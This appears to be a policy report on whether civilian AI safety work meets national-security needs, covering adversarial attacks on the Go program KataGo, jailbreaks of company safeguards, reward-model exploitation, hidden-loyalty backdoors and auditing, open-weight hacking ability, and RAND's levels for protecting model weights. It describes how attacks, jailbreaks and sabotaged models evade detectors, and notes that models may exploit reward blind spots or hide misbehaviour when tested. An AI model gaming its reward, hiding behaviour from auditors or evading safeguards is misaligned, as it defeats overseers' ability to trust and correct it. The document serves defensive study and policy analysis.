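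Repeating the training against this protected version produced an adversary with a different trick. It lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before the capture. This "cyclic" adversary was trained with about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. It won 97% of games against KataGo playing at a superhuman strength, but lost to human amateurs. A Go expert on the research team learned the trick from records of the adversary's games and used it, without a computer's help, to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

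Letting KataGo examine more possible future positions before each move helped but didn't solve the problem. It is already much stronger than the best human players when it examines 4,096 positions. When it examined ten million, which takes over an hour per move even on a powerful home computer, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games.

KataGo's team responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its practice games from cyclic positions. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions of KataGo with this training and tried two defences of their own. In one, KataGo and an adversary took turns to train against each other for nine rounds. In the other, the researchers built a new Go program around a vision transformer, a different kind of network, in case the design of KataGo's network was to blame. The table also includes the earlier rule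 against passing. The numbers in brackets are how many positions the defending program examined before each move.

| Defence | Against the known attack | Against a newly trained adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Rule against passing too soon | KataGo won all 1,000 games | The cyclic adversary won 96% (4,096) |
| Practice from cyclic positions | An early version won all 50 games (32) | A new cyclic adversary won 56% (65,536), and one with a different trick won 91% (512) |
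| Nine rounds of attack and defence | KataGo usually learned to win more than 95% | One adversary won 81% (512) but only 4% (4,096), and another won 42% (65,536) |
| Different kind of network | The new program lost 2.5% (512) | The adversary won 78% (65,536) |

Every defence worked well against the attack it was built for and much less well against a new one. Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring. People find these variations about equally easy to answer, but KataGo did not apply what it had learned from one to the next. The adversary that won 81% of its games needed less than 5% of the computing power used to train the program it beat.

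KataGo's developer gave an explanation in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a post about these experiments. Such rings are rare when the program plays against itself, so it gets too few examples to learn from. They also vary enormously in size, in the groups inside them and in the threats from outside. An adversary finds one or two variations that work and exploits them without discovering the rest, so fixing those leaves many that still work. In terms of the formulas, *p*(*x*) was tiny for these positions, and practice that improved KataGo's average play did little to improve its play in them.

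The attack that used a different trick has a similar cause. It led KataGo to give away two stones in a position where a rule against repeating positions prevented KataGo from recapturing. That rule rarely matters, and the developer found that the network's predictions did not account for it in the one kind of position where it matters.

Some of the experimental results were also encouraging. The defences made attacks require more computing power, and some adversaries failed when the defended program looked further ahead. Tseng and colleagues think training against a large enough collection of attacks might fully protect a Go program. In the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them.

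Wang and colleagues accept that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. The test also favoured the adversary, which could practise indefinitely against a fixed opponent. A criminal who practises on a company's chatbot risks losing the account, and the company can change the model in the meantime. But someone who has downloaded an open-weight model or stolen a private one can practise on a copy without being noticed. The Go results are therefore a better guide to what a well-equipped state could do than to what an ordinary fraudster could.

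### Will better models and market pressure solve it?

FAR.AI, whose staff took part in the Go experiments, built on the first of them in a broader essay, *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*. The essay disputes a common assumption among safety researchers, close to the spillover argument, that AI will naturally become robust as it grows more capable. Its evidence includes KataGo, the image classifiers, and language models that remained exploitable even after training against attacks. According to the essay, no AI system that does anything difficult was known to have withstood a well-resourced attack.

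The essay gives a 20% chance that researchers solve robustness before "transformative AI" arrives, roughly meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. It gives a 45% chance that they solve it afterwards and a 35% chance that they never do. "Solved" means only that nobody can practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe. The percentages are personal judgements from 2023, so they reflect the institute's confidence but add no evidence.

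The essay predicts that companies and governments will spend far more on robustness once much of the economy depends on AI that attackers can exploit, but that much of that money will arrive after vulnerable systems are in wide use. It also suggests that AI may make the research cheaper. It cites encryption as a precedent for defenders eventually winning, but warns that advances in AI will help attackers too.

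The essay is mainly about alignment. Companies often use one AI system to train another. For example, a "reward model" learns to predict human judgements and then scores a chatbot's answers during training. If the reward model has blind spots, the chatbot may learn to exploit them instead of giving good answers. This can happen without an outside attacker, because training itself reinforces whatever scores highly.

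One commenter on the essay replied that this kind of training only needs a reward model that is accurate for the answers the chatbot currently gives, not one that can withstand every attack. When the chatbot finds a blind spot, people see the bad answers during their checks, and their corrections repair the reward model. A less robust reward model therefore needs more human judgements, and the commenter believed that larger models tend to need fewer. Failures would also appear early and make the product worse, so companies would have a strong commercial reason to fix them.

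In the discussion that followed, FAR.AI's side partly agreed, but doubted that people could supply enough corrections. If each correction fixed only one blind spot, the model might need more corrections than people could provide, especially for tasks that the AI does better than they do. And if training rewarded bad behaviour even temporarily, later corrections might teach the model to hide the behaviour instead of dropping it.

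The commenter's reply is plausible for the use it describes. InstructGPT succeeded commercially with an imperfect reward model, and a developer training its own system can examine the answers, pause at any time, go back to an earlier version and try again. The reply is weaker if the people who check the answers can't tell good from bad, as FAR.AI's side pointed out. Neither side had measurements that could settle how many corrections a more capable model would need.

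None of those advantages applies against an adversary outside the company. Someone misusing a finished model tries to hide the attempts, may need to succeed only once, and won't send the bad answer back for correction. The commenter didn't claim otherwise, and agreed that there were many other important reasons to improve robustness. So scaling and commercial incentives may be enough for some uses of alignment training, but that is little reason to expect them to be enough against misuse or a military opponent.

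### Where alignment and security research overlap

Some research may serve both purposes with little change. A saboteur might train a model to favour a foreign state, or a training mistake might give it aims that nobody intended. Either way, the developer could end up with a model that behaves well in tests and badly in situations the tests don't cover. A tool that finds hidden behaviour might work whatever the cause, and it would help with the "sleeper agents" that Rosenblatt and Berg want removed from military systems.

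Researchers already study the two problems together. In alignment auditing, investigators look for hidden behaviour in a model without knowing what it is. *AuditBench* (2026) tests auditing tools on 56 models with implanted behaviours, including secret geopolitical loyalties, and finds that results vary widely between tools and models. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) borrows from research on deceptive models to study models that secretly serve a particular party. It reports that a narrow loyalty can escape auditors who only question the model from outside.

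Detectors also tend to depend on good guesses about the hidden behaviour. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reviews methods that reconstruct the behaviour's trigger, flag suspicious training examples or check a model's internal numbers for warning signs. Most assume that the trigger takes a certain form or need examples of the bad behaviour. At least one newer scanner avoids this by getting a model to output tampered examples that it memorised in training. General auditing can also find unexpected behaviour, but it is labour-intensive.

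A saboteur can exploit those assumptions. If the detector is public, the saboteur can test the sabotaged model against it and keep changing the model until it passes. Accidental training faults aren't tuned to evade the detector in this way, although a misaligned model that recognised it was being tested might also try to hide. A tool that catches every accidental fault in a company's own models could therefore still miss deliberate sabotage, so a defence ministry would want it tested against people trying to fool it.

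Civilian safety research probably overlaps more with security needs on methods that limit the damage when detection fails. FAR.AI's essay recommends isolating AI systems from one another and using several independent checks, much as a computer administrator gives each program only the permissions it needs. If an AI agent can't send files outside the organization, it can't leak them that way, whether a training mistake, a saboteur or a hidden command in a document causes it to try. Companies have a reason to develop such limits for agents they don't fully trust, and a military user could adopt many of them. These limits do much less to stop a malicious customer, who may want only an answer that the model is allowed to give, or a thief who has copied the weights.

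## How well do company safeguards hold against determined misuse?

Companies rely on several layers of safeguards against malicious customers, so that someone who gets past one layer still faces the others.

| Layer | How it works | Whom it is meant to stop | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusal | The developer trains the model to decline harmful requests. | People who ask openly | The model still has the knowledge, and a jailbreak may bring it out. |
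| Filters on inputs and outputs | Separate AI systems, called classifiers, check requests and answers and block harmful ones. | People who have talked the model out of refusing | A classifier may cover only one kind of harm, and it blocks some harmless questions. |
| Account monitoring | Software and staff look for suspicious patterns across many conversations and close accounts. | Persistent attackers, and those who split a harmful job into innocent-looking parts | It may act only after the harm has begun, and the adversary can open new accounts. |
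| Restricted access | Only customers whom the company has vetted can use the most dangerous abilities. | Strangers | Honest customers may have to settle for a weaker model. |

Some companies also pay outsiders to report jailbreaks, so that they can repair the flaws before many people use them.

### What government testers found

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has studied more than 30 advanced AI systems since November 2023. Its testers pose as attackers and look for universal jailbreaks, which work across a range of harmful requests. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, they found one for every system they tested. With these jailbreaks, models gave forbidden answers almost as accurate as those of similarly capable models with no safeguards.

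Some systems have become much harder to break. An expert needed only 10 minutes to defeat one system's protection against biological misuse, using a publicly known weakness. Another leading system, released six months later, took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new jailbreak. AISI expects that a beginner would need far longer.

The UK government presented this as a 40-fold improvement between model generations, but the figure compares only two systems, on one of the subjects with the strongest safeguards. AISI also measured only whether the models complied, not whether their answers were correct or easy enough for a beginner to use.

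The protection gained by making a jailbreak take seven hours of expert work depends on the adversary. If an expert charges £150 an hour, the new jailbreak costs about £1,000, which an intelligence service would hardly notice. An amateur who lacks the skill and doesn't know anyone who has it might give up. The extra time also gives the company more chances to notice the attempts and close the account.

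UK AISI's testers continued to break company safeguards in 2026. In February, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so hours of expert work may become a poor measure of how hard a system is to break. But the technique set off many filter warnings during its search, and a company could use these to catch an attacker if it monitored whole accounts and not just single messages.

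In July 2026 OpenAI published a safety report on its GPT-5.6 models. According to a summary of the report by Penligent, a security vendor, AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round of testing up to the launch. The testers developed some within hours, though they had much more access to the system than an ordinary user.

### Does protection spread from one harm to another?

AISI's tests show little sign that making a model refuse to help with biological weapons also makes it harder to misuse for fraud or hacking. The same model could take much longer to jailbreak for biological misuse than for other harms. *State of Jailbreaks*, a presentation by an AISI researcher (Davies, 2025), put the times at about five hours and 10 minutes, respectively. Safeguards were uneven even within one kind of misuse, and models answered some malicious requests without any jailbreak.

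Part of the difference may be that biological misuse is easier to defend against than hacking, whatever a company spends. Few people have an innocent reason to ask for help with a biological weapon, so a company can block such questions without annoying many customers. But a question about breaking into a computer may well come from the person who has to protect it.

The strength of safeguards differs between companies. AISI found that experts needed very different amounts of time to get past the safeguards on two recent systems, even though both tests concerned biological misuse. Simple jailbreaks that anyone could find worked on some systems, while others took specialists many hours. AISI attributes most of this variation to how much companies invest in building and testing defences, and to their decisions about which systems get the most advanced ones.

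Greater capability did little by itself. AISI compared models' scores on a standard science test with their resistance to attacks taken from a public competition. Capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097), which corresponds to a correlation of

√0.097 ≈ 0.31.

Ren and colleagues would have counted that as low. A more capable model can even be easier to attack if the system monitoring it is too weak to follow the conversation.

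These results count against the strong form of the spillover argument, because protection was strong only where a company had worked on that harm. But simple commercial neglect doesn't explain them either, because biological misuse is among the best-defended areas even though few customers would pay for that protection. Companies may have worked on it because they feared a catastrophe, expected regulation or employed people who cared about the problem. A government that relies on companies for protection against some other harm needs to check that they have also chosen to work on that harm.

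### Anthropic's filters for weapons questions

Anthropic published unusually detailed figures on the drawbacks of such a choice in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). Anthropic's researchers wrote a set of rules, called a constitution, describing which questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons a model should and shouldn't answer. They used a language model to produce many examples of both kinds of question and trained classifiers on them.

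The researchers tried 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks on a version of Claude, Anthropic's main model. The share that succeeded fell from 86% without the classifiers to 4.4% with them. The classifiers also raised the share of harmless requests that Claude refused by 0.38 percentage points and the computing power needed to run the system by 23.7%.

In a test of an earlier version, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to break it, and none found a universal jailbreak that got full answers to all ten forbidden questions. But that version refused too many harmless questions to be practical. Anthropic then put an improved version online for a week in February 2025 and invited the public to attack it. Of the 339 people who took part, four got through all eight levels of the challenge, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

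Anthropic began using classifiers of this kind in May 2025, with Claude Opus 4. In January 2026 it described a newer system that needed about 1% more computation and wrongly refused only 0.05% of harmless requests, or about 500 in a million. The 2025 system would wrongly refuse about 3,800 more per million than Claude did without it. In 1,700 hours of attacks on the newer system, testers found one serious weakness but no universal jailbreak.

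If such a filter adds nearly a quarter to the cost of running a model, a company has a strong reason to leave it out or use it only on its most capable model. That reason is much weaker when the filter adds only 1%. Research on preventing misuse made the protection cheaper as well as stronger, and other companies can copy the approach because Anthropic published it.

Anthropic organised these tests itself and had an interest in good results. The classifiers cover only questions about weapons of mass destruction, so a fraudster or hacker has to get past different safeguards, which may be much weaker.

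### A spying campaign that used Claude

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that hackers had used Claude to try to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and had broken into a small number of them. It said with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the hackers. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, with people making perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack.

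Claude's trained refusals failed because the hackers lied about the purpose of the work. Account monitoring worked better, because Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September, investigated for about ten days, closed the accounts as it found them, and told the victims and the authorities. This came too late to prevent every break-in, but it stopped a campaign that might otherwise have continued for months.

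Claude's mistakes also caused the hackers trouble. It sometimes reported finding passwords that didn't work, or presented public information as secret. But unreliability is a poor safeguard, because companies are working hard to remove it. A more reliable Claude would have helped these hackers more, unless Anthropic had also improved its defences against misuse.

Most of what the public knows about the case comes from Anthropic. Several security specialists complained that it had published too little technical detail for others to check its account or look for the same attackers on their own networks. Other companies may have missed similar campaigns, or found them and said nothing.

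Anthropic could detect the campaign only because the hackers ran Claude on the company's computers. Closing their accounts didn't take away their skills or stop them from using another model. If they had run an open-weight model on their own machines, no AI company could have detected them.

### Keeping the strongest hacking models from the public

Companies have recently gone further than filters and withheld some models from most customers. According to Gertz and Kilcrease, Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its Mythos model had found a dangerous number of previously unknown software flaws, and the company decided not to release the model to the public. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to selected organisations, including Microsoft, Google and the Linux Foundation, so that they could find and repair flaws in widely used software before attackers exploited them.

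OpenAI has also restricted the hacking abilities of GPT-6 Astra, which it began to release in September 2026. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests. In its launch announcement, OpenAI said it planned to widen access, with less restrictive cyber safeguards, through a programme called Daybreak.

Both programmes are deliberate security work. The companies gave up some sales, at least for a time, and had to decide whom to trust. This goes well beyond what the spillover argument predicts from ordinary product safety, but it shows that private companies will sometimes do such work without a defence contract.

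Safeguards help mainly by giving defenders time. AISI calls the period between when defenders learn of a dangerous ability and when malicious people can easily use it the "adaptation buffer". How much the buffer helps depends on how quickly defenders can act. They can quickly repair software that updates itself, but a biological threat might require a new vaccine, and a few months would rarely be enough to develop, test and distribute one.

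### Adversaries who use another model

A safeguard on one company's model doesn't restrict an adversary who uses another, and the alternatives are now quite good. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that since January the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed models, whose weights stay private, by an average of four months. On its index, which combines many tests into one score, the average gap was 8 points, about the same as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

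The gap in a particular skill may be larger than a general index shows. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, estimated the gap for hacking alone. AISI gave models 70 tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as closed models four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, matched a closed model five months older.

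AISI also tested whether models could carry out a long attack without human help. It used a simulated company network of about 20 computers, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse. The simulation had no defenders, so a model that succeeded there might still fail against a well-protected company.

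AISI estimated from these results that the lag was four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached a similar view, comparing GLM-5.2's general abilities to those of GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025. Some tests suggest a smaller gap. According to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), the security companies Graphistry and Semgrep found that GLM-5.2 performed on par with leading American models at investigating attacks and finding software flaws.

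Safeguards barely hindered AISI's tests of the open-weight models. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but the testers easily got around its refusals. Once people can download a model, its developer can't monitor how they use it, close their accounts, fix a weakness in every copy or withdraw the model. AISI adds that users can often reverse a model's refusal training cheaply. Davies reported that open-weight models were about 15 times easier to jailbreak than closed ones.

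They are also cheaper to run. AISI put the cost of one long attempt on the simulated network at about $85 for two of Anthropic's models, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. For $85, a criminal could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek's model, although it is less skilled and many attempts might fail at the same step.

AISI warns that the lag between closed and open-weight models may not stay the same. Mythos and GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had measured. If open-weight models took four to seven months to catch up, they would match these two between August and November 2026, but AISI says its results don't show whether they will. In a joint test published in July 2026, AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose weights its developer planned to release, still trailed the leading closed US models.

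Restrictions on closed models may also not stop their abilities from spreading. Graphistry suggested to Axios that Z.ai might have trained GLM-5.2 on the outputs of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 without permission. Z.ai didn't respond to Axios, and the accusation remains unproven. If it is true, the American companies needed to protect their models against copying as well as harmful requests.

Better safeguards on the leading models are still worth having, mainly for abilities that no open-weight model yet has and against people who wouldn't know how to run a model themselves.

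### Removing dangerous knowledge before release

If a developer can't control a model after releasing it, one remedy is to keep the model from learning the most dangerous material in the first place. Removing such knowledge later has worked badly. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) cites a series of studies in which a little hostile retraining defeated current unlearning methods. The knowledge isn't stored in one place, so a developer can't cut it out cleanly.

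In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers from AISI, the University of Oxford and the non-profit EleutherAI tried filtering the training data instead. They removed material related to biological threats before training models with 6.9 billion parameters, then retrained the finished models on the missing subject to simulate an attack. The filtered models resisted 10,000 rounds of adjustment on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words), an amount of text that the University of Oxford (2025) compares to as many as 25,000 scientific papers. Filtering was more than ten times as effective as earlier methods that developers applied after training, and the models did no worse on unrelated tasks.

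A filtered model can still use dangerous information if someone gives it the relevant documents or lets it search for them. Filtering seems better suited to biology than to hacking, because a model that can write and repair programs already has many of the skills needed to attack them.

The results are weaker for specialised biological models, which learn from genetic or protein sequences instead of ordinary text. The developers of Evo 2 left the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of its training data. But *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, from the AI company Scale, found that retraining could quickly restore excluded knowledge in some cases. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* concludes that filtering slows or deters adversaries but doesn't block them, since they can retrain an open-weight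 model if the missing data is public. In October 2026 AISI reported that filtering was effective and selective for protein models, but not necessarily durable.

Filtering also removes the knowledge for every user, including legitimate ones. A vaccine laboratory, for example, may need a model that understands dangerous viruses. Anthropic points out that a developer would have to train two models to offer versions with and without that knowledge. This would be prohibitively expensive for the largest models.

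AE Studio and Anthropic have tested a way to produce a model with and without most of its dangerous knowledge from one training run. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) add a small removable module to the model for each dangerous subject. When the model trains on a virology paper, it uses its general weights and its virology module together to predict the text. Training then updates the module more often than the general weights, which it sometimes leaves unchanged, so most of what the model learns about virology ends up in the module. The developer can delete the module for ordinary customers and keep it for vetted laboratories.

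The researchers measured what remained after deletion by comparison with a baseline model trained on all the data:

compute ratio = training the baseline needed to reach the same error ÷ the baseline's total training

A ratio of 1 means the model predicts text on a subject as well as the fully trained baseline. A ratio of 0.5 means it does only as well as the baseline did halfway through training. After deleting a module, the developer wants a low ratio for the module's subject and a ratio close to 1 for everything else.

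Researchers first trained a model of 26 million parameters on two million short children's stories. Four of the stories' 48 topics, such as aliens, each had their own module. This one modular model matched the performance of five separate models trained on differently filtered stories. The researchers then trained a model of 800 million parameters on web pages, code and scientific papers, with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code. Deleting a module was almost as effective as never training on the subject, and general performance stayed close to the baseline's. Hostile retraining restored little of the missing knowledge, whereas it restored nearly all of it in a model treated with an unlearning method.

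The researchers repeated the virology test at seven model sizes, up to 5 billion parameters. As the models grew, those without the module fell further behind the baseline on virology and recovered less when retrained. That is encouraging, but even without the module, the larger models were still better at virology in absolute terms than the smaller ones. A developer who wants to keep a model below a fixed level of danger therefore can't be sure that deleting a module from a very large model would be enough.

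In most of these tests, a simpler method did about as well, which was to train a model on filtered data and then train a small add-on for each dangerous subject. But when the researchers switched on all four at once, the modular model kept its performance, while the one with add-ons got worse. Because each module can be on or off, four of them allow 16 versions of a model from a single training run. Modules also worked better than filtering when the researchers removed the labels from half the training data, a realistic problem because nobody can correctly label every dangerous document on the internet.

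Roland and colleagues call the work preliminary, and Anthropic had not used it in any model it sells. The researchers tested how well the models predicted text, not whether a person could use them to do harm, and they still have to work out how to train a modular model to follow instructions. Their largest model was far smaller than leading companies' models. According to AE Studio's *Media & writing* page, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, named the method as promising in the company's July 2026 position on open-weight models. AE Studio has an interest in publicising that endorsement.

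A company could use the method to sell dangerous but useful knowledge to vetted laboratories without giving it to everyone else. The method wouldn't protect against a thief who copied the full model, including the modules. For an open-weight release, it would protect the public only if the developer left the modules out, and it can't change models people have already downloaded.

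## Which needs call for knowledge or protection that companies lack?

### Secret knowledge about nuclear weapons

A company that wants its model to refuse dangerous questions has to know which ones are dangerous. This is common knowledge for fraud or burglary, but governments keep secret much of what they know about building nuclear weapons. An AI company's staff may not be able to tell whether an answer about metals or explosives supplies something that a weapons programme lacks, and the people who do know may not be free to tell them.

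Anthropic dealt with this problem by working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. From April 2024, NNSA staff tested whether people could use Claude to help develop nuclear weapons. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), Anthropic believed this was the first time anyone had used a leading model in a top secret environment. After a year of testing, Anthropic and the NNSA began building a classifier that separates worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy.

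NNSA drew up a list of warning signs that Anthropic's staff could see without access to the secrets behind it, and Anthropic turned the list into a classifier. NNSA couldn't reveal classified information for testing, and Anthropic didn't want to hand over its users' conversations, so Anthropic generated artificial prompts from examples NNSA provided. There were more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. NNSA checked whether the classifier had labelled them correctly, Anthropic made changes, and they repeated the process.

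In the results Anthropic published in August 2025, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and raised no false alarms, and 96.2% of all its labels were correct. If all three figures come from the same test, they also reveal what was in it. Let *h* be the share of prompts that were harmful. The only errors were the 5.2% of harmful prompts that the classifier missed, so

0.052 × *h* = 1 − 0.962, which gives *h* ≈ 0.73.

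In a test of 300 prompts, about 220 would have been harmful and 80 harmless. Eighty harmless prompts are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3.5% of harmless conversations would still have about a 6% chance of flagging none of the 80.

False alarms matter because real attempts to build a nuclear weapon are so rare. If ten in a million conversations about nuclear subjects were harmful, a classifier with a false-alarm rate of 1% would catch nine or ten of them and also flag about 10,000 harmless ones. When Anthropic began running the classifier on a share of Claude's real traffic, it wrongly flagged some conversations from people asking about nuclear weapons because of news from the Middle East. A second system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, recognised them as harmless. The classifier also caught test questions from Anthropic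 employees who didn't know it was running.

The test provides little evidence of how the classifier would perform against an adaptive adversary. Anthropic wrote the prompts from NNSA's examples, so the test measured how well the classifier had learned the list of warning signs. A weapons scientist who disguised each question as something else might avoid every sign on the list.

Anthropic already had the civilian technique, which resembles a spam filter, and NNSA had the knowledge to direct it at the right conversations. NNSA gained a way to look for nuclear misuse in a commercial service that it doesn't run. Anthropic also planned to share the approach with other companies through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. This supports the weak form of the spillover argument but counts against the strong form, because Anthropic couldn't have written NNSA's list.

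### Government testers and classified benchmarks

Government institutes give companies this kind of help more regularly. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that both institutes tested the company's systems at various stages of development. The work began as occasional consultation and became continuous, but stayed voluntary. Anthropic values the institutes' expertise in national security, including cybersecurity.

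The institutes can also compare rival companies' systems, as AISI has done with more than 30. A company can attack its own safeguards, but it normally can't examine a competitor's unreleased model to see whether the competitor has found a better defence. An outside tester also has less reason to stop looking for flaws before a launch. These advantages depend on the companies' continued consent, because an institute without legal powers can't demand access to a model.

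President Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, extends government testing of hacking abilities. Section 3 of the order, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave officials 60 days to set up the following arrangements:

- a classified process for measuring models' advanced hacking abilities, with results shared with developers "as appropriate"
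- a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model", a decision that the director of NSA makes after consulting other officials
- a voluntary scheme in which developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners
- cooperation between developers and the government in choosing those partners, so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

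Classified tests can include material that a public test can't. The NSA could use unpatched software flaws or methods it has seen foreign hackers use. Secret questions are also unlikely to end up in a model's training data, where they would make the model look more skilled than it is. But a developer may learn only that its model crossed the threshold, and outsiders can't check whether the threshold is sensible. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, accepts that few people would object to the individual cybersecurity measures but finds that the order lacks openness and accountability.

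The order covers much less than the three security needs. Section 3 deals only with hacking, so it sets up no similar process for biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. It also states that nothing in it authorises a compulsory licence or approval before a model's release. One of the order's stated aims is to protect American intellectual property from theft, but none of its instructions specifically covers guarding model weights.

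### Five levels of protection against theft

Companies have always had a commercial reason to guard their weights, but a foreign intelligence service may put far more effort into stealing them than any competitor or criminal would. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) sets out what it would take to stop each kind of thief. It draws on interviews with 32 people, including 14 senior employees of leading AI companies and six government specialists in information security. The report identifies 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff and breaking in with weapons, and defines five security levels.

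| Level | Whom it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort or have no particular target | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies and disloyal employees | Software that lets staff use the weights without easily copying them, and two independent layers of security |
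| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers, who can carry out more than 100 a year | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, and four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most of the few operations to which the most capable states give top priority | Weights stored on a completely isolated network, very strict limits on suppliers, and eight independent layers |

The hardware limit at SL4 relies on the size of the weights, which can run to terabytes. A thief who can send out a gigabyte per second needs about half an hour to copy two terabytes of weights. If the hardware allows only a megabyte per second, copying them takes 23 days, which gives the company much longer to notice. Some of the experts thought companies could impose such limits without much harm to legitimate use, but others thought the limits would be both ineffective and very disruptive.

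If a state's hackers had an independent 50% chance of defeating each layer of security, they would get past two layers 25% of the time and eight layers 0.4% of the time. But they can bypass every layer if they find one badly protected copy of the model's weights, such as one a researcher left on a laptop. RAND therefore warns that spending more on one kind of defence doesn't make up for a gap in another.

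RAND judged eight of the 38 methods to be probably out of reach for amateurs, criminals and insiders but feasible for states. A company that protects its trade secrets only against the first three groups has no reason to defend against those eight. The spillover argument's third premise clearly fails here, because ordinary commercial security can be excellent by its own standard and still not stop a state's spies.

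RAND concluded that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. Its other findings suggest why:

- Companies can't learn enough about the attackers from public evidence. Many of the national security specialists said that the public never heard about the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of.
- Some of the equipment doesn't exist. RAND recommends developing special hardware that would let a model answer questions while keeping its weights locked inside.
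- At the higher levels, companies need staff with experience of facing intelligence agencies, and suppliers they can trust not to have planted anything in a chip or a program.
- SL4 and SL5 make work slower and less convenient, which is a serious cost for a company racing its competitors.

The levels rest on expert judgement, and the experts disagreed most about the highest ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough to stop every adversary, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Some insisted that only a few dozen people should have access to the weights, which others considered unnecessary or unworkable. RAND also lists US intelligence agencies among the organisations that invested heavily in security and still suffered severe breaches, so government help doesn't guarantee success.

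Securing the weights also doesn't protect everything worth stealing. In a follow-up report, RAND considers the techniques for making better models, which are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. Competitors can also try to copy a model by training their own on its answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* reports that Anthropic accused companies including China's Moonshot and DeepSeek of copying its models.

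### What Anthropic says it can't do alone

It is hard to find out which security level a company has reached, because companies don't publish this. The speaker in *Security*, a FAR.AI talk on protecting data centres and weights, could offer only a personal estimate.

Anthropic has published more about its plans than about its current security level. Since May 2025 it has applied protections it calls AI Safety Level 3 to its more capable models. They are meant to protect the weights well against most attackers, but Anthropic says in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of its safety goals, that it can't promise a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers. The roadmap doesn't match these protections to one of RAND's levels.

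Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the voluntary framework that it rewrote in February, is more definite about what future models will need. It recommends security roughly at SL4 for models that could help a moderately resourced team with expert support make new biological or chemical weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. It recommends the same for models that could speed up AI research enough to fit two years of progress into one. But Anthropic presents these as recommendations for the whole industry and writes that it "cannot commit" to following them by itself.

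Under its earlier, stricter policy, Anthropic promised to pause development if it couldn't put the required protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. Anthropic now gives two reasons why it can't keep such a promise alone.

The strongest protections may be impossible for a single company to achieve. Anthropic (2026) cites RAND's finding about SL5 as an example in a post about its new policy. Competition is another obstacle. Anthropic argues that if it paused while less careful companies carried on, those companies would set the pace and the world might be less safe.

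Only the first reason is about missing knowledge and equipment, which a government could help to supply. The second would remain even if every company knew how to reach SL4, because the first company to accept the cost could fall behind. Governments could deal with this by requiring the same protection from every company. A company also has an interest in claiming that its competitors make a safeguard unaffordable, and outsiders can't easily check that claim.

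Anthropic's own dates suggest that protection could arrive late. The company thinks it plausible that its systems will be able to automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. That would call for security at about SL4. But its target date for a broad programme of security improvements is July 2027, and it aims to complete only a strong majority of them by then.

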